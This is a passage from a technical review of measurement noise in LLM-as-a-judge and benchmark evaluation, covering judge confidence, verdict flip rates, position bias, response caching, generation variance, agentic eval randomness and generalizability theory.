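But the evidence that this happened with Llama 2 70B is weak. Every candidate in the main experiments was a Llama 2 model, so the results can't show whether the judge is especially confident about models from its own family or equally confident about others. Llama 2 70B was also the most confident judge when comparing Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 13B, where both candidates belong to its family and a preference for that family would not obviously favor either.

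Llama 2 70B's scores on the PandaLM test set support the same conclusion. With the verdict first, it scored answers 1.04 points higher than the other five judges did on average. With the reasoning first, the difference was only 0.17, but its confidence hardly changed, going from 0.960 to 0.966. If self-preference were the main source of the confidence, one would expect it to fall along with the generosity. This isn't conclusive, because reasoning tends to raise confidence anyway and could have hidden a fall. A better test would have Llama 2 70B judge answers from an unrelated family of models under the same prompt.

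A judge with position bias can also be highly confident. If it assigns a 90% probability to whichever answer comes first, its average confidence over both orders is still 90%.

### Other ways to obtain a judge's confidence

Many providers don't return token probabilities, which is why Xie and colleagues left out Claude. According to Qi and colleagues, no version of Claude offered them as of March 2026, and OpenAI's reasoning models don't return them when reasoning is on. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test request sent to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities, for at most 20 tokens at each position.

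Where the probabilities are available, there are ways to avoid relying on a single piece of reasoning. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the judge argue for every possible verdict in turn. They then measured how probable each verdict was after each argument, and averaged:

uᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of possible verdicts, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of verdict i after an argument for verdict j. Suppose the options are 6, 7 and 8. If 7 has probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 after the three arguments, its average is 0.85, and the judge favours 7 whichever score it has just argued for. If each score is probable only after the argument for it, all three averages will be near a third. The method labels a verdict as low in uncertainty when it matches the judge's original choice and only its average is above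 a chosen threshold.

This takes n + n² calls, or 12 for three options and 110 for a scale from 0 to 9. It also measures something slightly different from repeatability, because all the arguments count equally, including ones the judge would almost never write unprompted. And a judge with a strong bias could give the same wrong verdict throughout.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can examine the model's internal activations as well as its token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three models judge their own answers to maths problems by saying yes or no. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to predict whether each answer was correct. Reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest probe scores caught between 1 and 23 percentage points more of the errors than using the yes/no probability did, depending on the model and dataset.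 The activations therefore contain useful information that is missing from the final token. But the probe needs labelled answers for training, and it did worse when the researchers moved it to another dataset and changed some of the model's settings at the same time.

The only approach that works with practically any model is to ask the judge how confident it is, which researchers call verbalised confidence. Studies usually find that judges overstate their confidence, as Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that earlier models often gave one of a few round numbers. In its tests of how faithful texts are to their sources, the newest leading models' yes/no verdicts captured more of the information in their stated confidence than older models' verdicts did.

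Current judges still give their verdicts very high probabilities on some tasks where they do little better than chance. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked judges for a verdict and a probability for each permitted answer, with no explanation. GPT-6 Astra gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 in 2,883 of 3,000 judgements about whether an answer matched the supplied evidence. This confidence was mostly justified, as GPT-6 Astra was right 98% of the time on a sample of 240 whose faulty labels the team had corrected. On general answers with no evidence to check against, GPT-5.4 gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.96 but agreed with the human labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would have achieved 50%.

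Xie and colleagues compared stated confidence and token probabilities with a third method, which is to sample several judgements at temperature 0.7 and see how consistent they are. They used the six general-purpose judges and the MT-Bench comparisons:

| Judge | Token probability | Stated confidence | Consistency over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.891 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.848 | 0.755 | 0.804 |
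| Llama 3 70B | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.776 | 0.725 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.764 | 0.696 |

They conclude that all three methods show the same patterns, but the agreement between token probability and stated confidence depends almost entirely on Llama 2 70B, which comes first in every column. Without it, the rank correlation between the two is 0.10. GPT-4o, for example, is last by token probability and third by stated confidence. For the same five judges, the rank correlation between token probability and consistency is 0.90. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference makes sense. When the judge gives its verdict first, the verdict's token probability determines how often sampling will repeat it, while a stated confidence is just more text that the judge has generated.

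## What happens when the same judge is asked again

The most direct way to measure evaluation uncertainty is to run the judge many times on the same question, answers and prompt, and count how often its verdict changes. This takes more compute than reading token probabilities, but it works with any model and captures variation in the judge's reasoning as well as in its final token.

### An early attempt with McDonald's omega

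Schroeder and Wood-Doughty tried this in 2024. They took 55 questions from three benchmarks and had five small open models answer each one. Three other small models then chose the best of the five answers, 100 times per question. To summarise the repeats, the researchers used McDonald's omega, a reliability coefficient from psychology. It treats the result of each run as a hidden "true" judgement multiplied by a loading λ, plus an error with variance θ. When the errors of different runs are independent,

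ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

where both sums run over all 100 runs. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. At temperature 0, it was exactly 1 for every judge on every benchmark.

The values below 1 are hard to interpret. The formula gives the reliability of all 100 runs combined. If every run has the same loading and error, it reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula, and an omega of 0.70 for 100 runs means a reliability of only 0.02 for a single run. Individual verdicts would then be almost pure chance, which is implausible at a temperature of 0.25. Omega is also calculated from numbers, while the judges chose between answers labelled A to E in random order. If the calculation turned those letters into 1 to 5, it counted a switch from A to E as a bigger change than a switch from A to B, even though the order was random.

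The same judges were much more consistent when they only had to mark answers as correct or incorrect against a known solution. Omega was about 0.99, and the accuracy they reported for the candidate hardly changed between runs. The difference between the two tasks is probably real, even if the absolute values aren't meaningful.

### How often a verdict flips

Yagubyan used a simpler measure, the flip rate, which is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

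flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict) / (all runs)

If 50 runs give 40 verdicts for A, 8 for B and 2 ties, the flip rate is 20%. With three possible verdicts, it can reach 67%.

The experiment used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini (2024) and GPT-4.1 mini (2025), compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1.

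| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |

The average across both judges is 13.6%, but few questions are close to it. On most questions the judge gave nearly the same verdict every time, and on about a quarter its verdicts were split almost evenly. The unstable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning, but each category had only two to four questions, so the differences could be due to chance.

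Yagubyan concludes that roughly one in seven verdicts would change on a second run. The true figure is a little higher, because the flip rate compares each run with the majority verdict, not with another run. If a question has a flip rate of f and only two verdicts occur, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f), which is 32% for a flip rate of 20%. Applying this formula to each question gives at least 18% for both judges, or more than one verdict in six.

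These pairs were a deliberately hard test because both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge would presumably flip less often between a good answer and a bad one. Twenty-nine questions are too few to estimate the average precisely, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about 8% to 20%.

The judges also scored each answer on its own, 50 times. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. With 50 scores per answer, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.12 points, so 0.36 is small but probably real. Yagubyan sees a paradox in judges that pick clear winners when their own scores are so close, but a judge asked which answer is better, however slightly, can choose consistently even when it would give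 both a 9.

### How much of the flipping is due to answer order

Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers in each trial, so a judge that always chose the first one would have a flip rate near 50% even if the judge itself had no randomness.

The paper uses "A" in one place for the answer shown first and in another for GPT-4o mini's answer, so it is unclear what a verdict of "A" means. It probably means GPT-4o mini's answer, because many questions had no flips. If it meant the answer shown first, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would seem to flip half the time. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, A won the majority on 72% of questions. The paper calls this "position bias", but it may be the model's preference for its own answers, a possibility Yagubyan acknowledges.

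A second experiment helps to separate the effect of order from chance. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. If those trials also randomised the order, verdicts that depended only on position would have kept flipping, so order can explain only a small part of GPT-4o mini's original rate. For GPT-4.1 mini, it could explain more than half, and one question still had a flip rate of 50%, as one would expect if position alone decided the verdict.

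Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the questions. It asked for the same decision, but the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so the difference in wording may not explain all five changes. Some may also be due to chance, on questions where the judge's verdicts were almost evenly split.

### How many runs a stable verdict takes

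A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority of 3 runs matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs about 95%.

That average of 11 hides a large difference between questions. For those with flip rates below 10%, three runs were enough to reach 95%. For the others, 15 runs reached only 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 runs as the number needed for 95% on hard questions, but its own results put that number above 50.)

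Majority voting makes slow progress on hard questions because it needs many runs when the judge's preference is weak. If a judge prefers A in 60% of runs, the majority of 11 runs is A only 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs. If it prefers A in 54% of runs, reaching 95% takes about 420. Finding such a slight preference isn't worth that many runs, so it makes more sense to stop after a few and record the share of verdicts for each answer, or call the pair a tie.

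Voting also recovers only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. The figure of 11 comes from runs at temperature 1, but Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature 0. At temperature 0 the runs mostly repeat one another, so the vote can be unanimous even when the decision was close.

### Judges that repeat themselves and are still biased

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger study with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. They had 17 of the judges repeat their judgements three to five times on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. They measured test–retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. All runs used temperature 0, with the models' built-in reasoning turned off or kept short where possible.

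| Judge | MT-Bench: test–retest | MT-Bench: verdicts changed by swapping order | JudgeBench: test–retest | JudgeBench: verdicts changed by swapping order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
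| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, but its position bias on MT-Bench was 0.192, meaning that one position won about 69% of the comparisons when it should have won half. It also chose the correct answer on JudgeBench only 65% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, had a position bias of 0.125.

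A judge can repeat a biased verdict as easily as a fair one, so what Norman and colleagues call the consistency–bias paradox isn't very paradoxical. High repeatability doesn't make bias more likely, either. Of the eight judges with a test–retest reliability above 0.95 on MT-Bench, six had a position bias below 0.06. The finding that a consistent judge can be biased is useful mainly as a warning against reporting repeatability as the only evidence that a judge is sound.

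High repeatability is also easy to reach at temperature 0, because even a 51% preference for A usually produces the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

Both studies tested GPT-4o mini, which allows a rough check. On MT-Bench at temperature 0, 2.5% of its verdicts differed from the majority, close to the 2.8% that Yagubyan found at the same setting. This suggests that the difference between the two studies' headline figures comes mostly from temperature, more than from the closeness of Yagubyan's pairs. The comparison isn't exact, because a few runs understate the flip rate. If a judge's true split is 60/40, three runs will show a flip rate of 24% on average, instead of 40%.

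### Why temperature 0 still allows different verdicts

None of the 17 judges reached a test–retest reliability of 1. One of the causes mentioned earlier is floating-point rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

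To get exactly repeatable program outputs in *MLIRBench*, a benchmark of reasoning about compiler code, Maganti, Gao and colleagues (2026) had to turn off optimisations that reorder floating-point sums. A language model performs billions of these operations for each token, and a provider's hardware may order them differently depending on which other users' requests it is processing at the same time. The resulting differences are tiny and matter mainly when options are nearly tied.

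*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev five times on the same set of chemistry answers. Jev gave identical probabilities all five times for only 4% to 36% of the items, depending on the format of the question. But under the two formats with published figures, its verdict changed at least once on only about 3% of the items, and the average probability for those items was always within 0.1 of one half.

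A judge that writes text has more chances to diverge from one run to the next. In the same study's spot check, a language-model judge called Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items (87%).

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, doesn't stop scores from varying at temperature 0, because there are no draws to fix. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and its scores still varied. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty did get perfect repetition at temperature 0, perhaps because they ran small models on their own hardware, where no other users' requests were processed alongside theirs.

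### When a cache answers in place of the judge

A judge can also appear perfectly consistent in a repeat experiment when it is not. Some services store each response and return the stored copy when they receive the same request again, so the second request never reaches the judge.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied how small a difference judge-scored benchmarks can detect. At first, 99.8% of its repeated judgements were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, so the judge noise appeared to be zero. Anand noticed the problem because the study logged the identifier of every response, and the repeats had the same identifiers as the originals, which meant they were copies rather than new judgements.

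With prompt caching, unlike response caching, the model still generates a new response to each request, so the repeats are real. The provider saves only its processing of the input, which makes later calls cheaper. Anand recommends that papers disclose whether their requests passed through a service that caches responses. Norman and colleagues turned response caching off, and the second Luna run bypassed it. A study that reports near-perfect repeatability at temperature 1 without mentioning caching deserves some suspicion, especially if the judge's written explanations are also identical.

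### Benchmarks whose averages barely move

Several benchmark teams have found that their scores change little when the same judge is run again, even though more than a tenth of a judge's verdicts can change between runs.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, had AI agents rebuild 1,000 scientific figures as editable slides. They tested ten combinations of model, software and method, and GPT-5.4 gave each of the 10,000 slides a score out of 100 in each of three runs. Scores for a single slide varied by about three points between runs, but the average for each combination moved by at most 0.4 points. Only two combinations changed places in the ranking, and they were statistically tied.

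Averaging explains most of this. If the error on each slide has a standard deviation of three points and the errors are independent, the error in an average of 1,000 slides has a standard deviation of 3/√1000, or about 0.1 points. The observed movement was somewhat larger. Seven of the ten averages were slightly lower over three runs than in the first run, and none was higher, so the judge may have given slightly higher scores throughout the first run. A shift like that affects every combination equally and doesn't change the ranking.

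Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge 200 samples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. This is little compared with the range of the 39 models' scores, which ran from 0.46 to 0.78 on summarisation. But 39 models spread over that range are only about 0.008 apart on average, so judge noise alone could reorder neighbours. (Switching to a different judge changed individual scores two to four times as much as re-running the same one.)

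Maganti and colleagues re-judged 900 saved responses from nine models three times with GPT-5.4 mini. Every model's average stayed within 1.15 points of its original score on a 100-point scale. The top three models kept their order, but GPT-4.1 mini, which was ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the original scores, fell behind it in the first and third new runs. A program computes a third of each score, so the totals vary less than the judge's own scores. Maganti and colleagues warn that averages can hide disagreement about individual answers.

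### Does judge noise simply average out?

A benchmark designer could reasonably object that nobody reads the individual verdicts, so it doesn't matter if some of them flip, as long as the total is stable. A small calculation shows how far this is true.

Suppose a judge compares a candidate with a rival on 100 questions, and every verdict is a win or a loss. On 70 questions the judge is nearly settled, with a flip rate of 2%, and on the other 30 it is unsure, with a flip rate of 40%. On average, one run will then contain 70 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.40 = 13.4 minority verdicts, almost exactly Yagubyan's average. If the flips are independent, the variance of the number of wins is

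70 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 30 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 8.6

and the standard deviation is 2.9 wins, or 2.9 percentage points. Between two runs, about 17 individual verdicts will change but the win rate will typically move by only about 4 points, because some wins turn into losses while some losses turn into wins.

Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as a "noise budget" of about 14 incorrect outcomes per 100 questions. If two candidates each face the same rival under these conditions, judge noise will reverse a true gap of 3 points in about 23% of runs and a true gap of 10 points in fewer than 1%. Yagubyan's argument that the noise could plausibly reverse gaps of up to 10 points between neighbouring models therefore overstates the danger for the larger gaps.

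So the objection is right about large averages, and it gets stronger as the benchmark grows:

| What the win rate covers | Standard deviation from judge noise |
|---|---|
| One of the unsure questions | 49 points |
| The 30 unsure questions | 8.9 points |
| All 100 questions | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 questions in the same mix | 0.9 points |

Repeating all 100 questions ten times would also reduce the noise to 0.9 points, and would take as many judge calls as asking 1,000 questions once. If only the total matters, new questions are usually a better use of money because they also make the benchmark more representative.

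Even in a very large average, the flips don't cancel completely, for the same reason that random mistakes distorted the accuracy scores earlier. Suppose the judge usually prefers the candidate on 50 of the settled questions and 20 of the unsure ones. The candidate then wins 70% of the questions by majority verdict, but its win rate averages 65.4% over many single runs. Both figures are legitimate, but a leaderboard shouldn't mix models scored by majority vote with models scored from one run.

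The objection also does not apply when someone needs the individual verdicts. A company that uses a judge to decide whether one reply is safe to send gets a single verdict, and the second row of the table applies to a researcher who reports results for a category of 30 questions. ReFigBench gives some idea of how much relying on a single run lowers agreement with people. The first GPT-5.4 run agreed with 72% of people's preferences between two slides, and the average of three runs agreed with about 75%, though the treatment of exact ties may account for some of the gain.

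When developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model to prefer one answer over another, a flipped verdict trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. These errors partly cancel over many thousands of pairs, as they do in a benchmark. They don't cancel when a developer generates several answers and keeps only the one with the highest score, because the judge probably overrated that answer by chance. With ten equally good answers and the standard deviation of 0.6 points that Yagubyan measured, the top score will on average be about 0.9 points too high. Scoring the chosen answer again would remove the exaggeration from its score, but the choice would still be no better than a random one.

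## What happens when the evaluated model answers again

A candidate model may write a different answer each time it gets the same question, and grading one answer repeatedly does not measure that variation. It is easiest to study on benchmarks with an answer key, such as programming problems with automated tests, because a program does the grading and nearly all the variation between runs comes from the candidate.

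### Two kinds of noise in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the standard statistics of experiments to language-model benchmarks, and much of the later work builds on this framework. Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If A is the candidate's score on an item, the law of total variance says that

Var(A) = Var(E[A | item]) + E[Var(A | item)]

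E[A | item] is the candidate's average score on one item over many attempts. It is higher for easy items than for hard ones, so the benchmark score depends partly on which items the benchmark includes. The first term measures this item-sampling noise, and the second measures generation noise, which is how much the score on a single item varies between attempts, averaged over all items.

Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of getting each easy item right and a 30% chance on each hard one, and half the items are easy. Its average score is 60%. The item-sampling variance is 0.3², or 0.09, because the expected score on each group is 30 points from the average. The generation variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. The total is 0.24, so the standard error (the typical error of an average) on a 100-item benchmark is 4.9 points. Generation variance alone would give a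 standard error of 3.9 points.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different uncertainties. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. Someone who cares only about those questions can ignore item-sampling noise and use the 3.9. Most people also want to use a benchmark score to judge how a model would do on similar questions, so they need the 4.9.

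A single run can't separate the two kinds of noise. With right-or-wrong scoring, the total variance at 60% accuracy is always 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even for a candidate that gets the same 60% of items right every time. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, point out that one run per task might give the same score as five, but the evaluator couldn't know this. They suggest using part of the budget for second attempts at randomly chosen tasks. With 1,100 answers from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave 15 of 16 model configurations narrower confidence intervals, on average, than picking runs at random. The median reduction was 31%.

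Repeated runs can also lead to misleading estimates of uncertainty. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran each of 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because five attempts at one problem give little information about other problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems alone.

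### Comparing two candidates on the same items

People usually want to know which of two candidates is better. If both answered the same items, a paired comparison subtracts one score from the other on each item before averaging:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so when two candidates answer the same items, the covariance is positive and the difference between their scores is less noisy. But pairing cancels only the difficulty that the candidates share. It doesn't remove generation noise, which is independent for each candidate. Averaging K answers per item divides the variance from generation noise by K.

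Wang compared models in pairs across many benchmarks, using millions of results on individual items. After pairing, generation noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per model to each, its standard error was around twice as large. Wang also found a rule of thumb for one answer per item. The standard error of the gap between two candidates is about the same as the standard error of one candidate's score:

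SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the candidate's accuracy and N is the number of items.

The rule follows from a simple model of difficulty. Suppose two equally good candidates have the same chance of success on each item, and these chances are more often near 0% or 100% than in the middle. In Wang's version of this model, at 50% accuracy, half of each candidate's variance of 0.25 comes from item sampling and half from generation noise. Pairing removes the item-sampling half from both candidates, leaving 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, the original variance of one candidate.

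HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, shows how much this matters. For two candidates near 50% accuracy:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 3.9 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 3.9 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

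Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Some noise remains in the last row because item difficulty isn't exactly the same for all real candidates.

A true gap that only just equals the threshold will reach significance about half the time. To detect a gap 80% of the time, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 11 points for a paired comparison with one answer per item. Miller gives the minimum detectable difference as

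δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/N)

Here ω² is the item-sampling variance that remains after pairing, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the candidates' generation variances. In Miller's example with 198 items, sampling ten answers per item instead of one lowers δ from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example sets ω² to 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which would make the figures 12.9 and 6.8. With the corrected value, getting δ below 5.7 points would take more items, however many answers were sampled per item.

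Repetition looks less useful in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by at most 14%, because a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. But the 14% limit applies to a single model's score, which includes all the variance from differences in difficulty between problems. If two such models' chances of success had a correlation of 0.8 across problems, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the paired difference between their scores by about 39%.

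Temperature probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 for most models, which keeps answers fairly similar from run to run. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise came from item sampling at temperature 0.2 and from generation at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a candidate's chances of success on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item-sampling variance is 1/12 and the generation variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the candidate always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each item either always right or always wrong. The total is still 1/4, but all of it is now item-sampling variance, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the score, which rises from 67%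 to 75% if the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging over many answers estimates how often a single answer will be right, which isn't always what a user needs. In one of Wang's examples, candidate A is right 60% of the time on every question and candidate B 90%. If users take the majority answer from many attempts, both will score close to 100%. In another, A has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B has the better average, but A is more useful to someone who can reliably check solutions, because with enough attempts it will solve every problem. Enough answers will also make a gap between 60% and 61% statistically significant, whether or not the gap matters.

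Nor does response uncertainty measure quality. A candidate that is right 10% of the time on an item has the same generation variance, 0.09, as one that is right 90% of the time. A candidate that is always wrong has none. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that several models each attempted three times. Doubao scored 0.10 every time, while Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. Doubao was the more consistent and Qwen was sometimes nearly right. (Response confidence has the same limitation, since a model can assign high probabilities to every word of a false answer.)

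### Agents, tools and infrastructure

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, so a small difference in an early step can change everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software problems. They used two scaffolds (programs that give the model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The highest and lowest scores for each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

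Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread, but it cut the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% on one of the scaffolds. In one case at temperature 0, two runs of another model produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "Let me search" run looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

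With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average at its recommended temperature. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and the total standard error for a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks is 2.1 points. Generation noise therefore accounts for about half the total variance, in line with Wang's model of difficulty.

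Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement about 36. That many runs is enough to compare agents on these 500 tasks but not to support a claim about similar tasks, because the standard deviation doesn't include the noise from sampling the tasks.

Other benchmarks show similar instability. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature 0. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. Most of the variation in its overall score came from whether it completed the task, not from the judge's scores. However, *AgentLens* used a mid-range model by design, and a much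 stronger or weaker one would probably have fewer borderline cases.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the improved programs on a million flights the agents had never seen. They tested six combinations of agent program and model 52 times each. Among runs that followed the rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two agent programs on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Because the experiment used only one task, it can't show whether the same agent program would win on others.

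The computers that run the tests also affect the results. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which used a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. Under the strict limits, some runs failed because brief spikes in memory use crashed them. With more generous limits, the agent could also try approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

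A fixed resource limit acts more like a bias, although Anthropic calls this noise. A team that reruns the benchmark on its own servers will get the same advantage or disadvantage each time, so the spread between its runs won't reveal the problem. Recording and matching the limits would reveal it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its limits with Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with plenty of resources first and then choose limits that don't affect the scores.

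### Why judging a stored answer again doesn't help

Many benchmarks that use a judge store one answer per item. Suppose candidate A explains correctly why ice floats in 80% of its answers and says that cold things rise in the other 20%. If the judge gives the correct explanation 7.15 on average and the false one 2, A's average score is 6.12. A researcher who stored a correct answer and had the judge score it a thousand times would estimate A's score at 7.15 with a standard error of 0.02, but that estimate would be about one point too high.

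With K answers to an item, each judged J times, the variance from generation and judge noise is

σ²_gen/K + σ²_judge/(K·J)

Judging each answer more times increases J but does not change the first term. In this example, σ²_gen is 4.24 and σ²_judge is still 0.43. Judging one stored answer ten times leaves a typical error of 2.07 points. Judging ten answers once each reduces it to 0.68 points with the same number of judge calls, though the candidate has to write nine more answers.

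Fan and colleagues found stable averages when they judged 10,000 slides three times, but the same limitation applies. Each agent had rebuilt each figure only once, so judging the slides again couldn't show how much another attempt would change the scores. The effect on the averages is probably small, because each agent rebuilt 1,000 figures. Even if a slide's score varied by 10 points between attempts, the average would typically move by only about 0.3 points. For a benchmark with 30 items, it would typically move by about 1.8 points.

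## Experiments that vary items, answers and judges together

If a candidate answers each item ten times and one judge scores each answer once, researchers can see how much the scores vary, but only under that judge. Another judge might have been stricter or preferred a different candidate. To measure differences between judges as well, researchers have every candidate answer every item and several judges each score every answer. Statisticians call this a crossed design, and generalizability theory is the standard way to analyse one.

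### Splitting the error by source

Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. The classical equation, X = T + E, splits an observed score X into a true score T and a single error term E, whose size depends on what the experimenter repeats. Generalizability theory gives each source of error its own variance. It uses the term "facet" for anything that could acceptably have been different, such as the judge or the set of items.

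A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how precise another design would be, for example one with half the items and three times as many judges.

Some variance comes from a combination of sources. Suppose judge P gives candidates A and B average scores of 7 and 6. If judge Q gives them 8 and 7, Q is more lenient, but the two judges agree about the gap. If Q instead gives them 6 and 7, the judges are equally lenient overall but disagree about which candidate is better, which is an example of a candidate-by-judge interaction.

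Which parts of the variation in scores count as error depends on how people use the scores. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, distinguishes relative error, which affects comparisons between the things being scored, from absolute error, which also includes anything that raises or lowers all the scores together. Only relative error can change a ranking, but any absolute error can change which things meet a fixed pass mark.

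Kishore's worked example has three models score 120 short texts by language learners, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. Repeated runs agree closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but a single score has a reliability of 0.74 when the other models and wordings count as acceptable alternatives. Five runs of one model raise the reliability to 0.78, while one run of each of the three models raises it to 0.87. The data are simulated, so these figures aren't evidence about real judges.

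### How much one candidate's score depends on the judge

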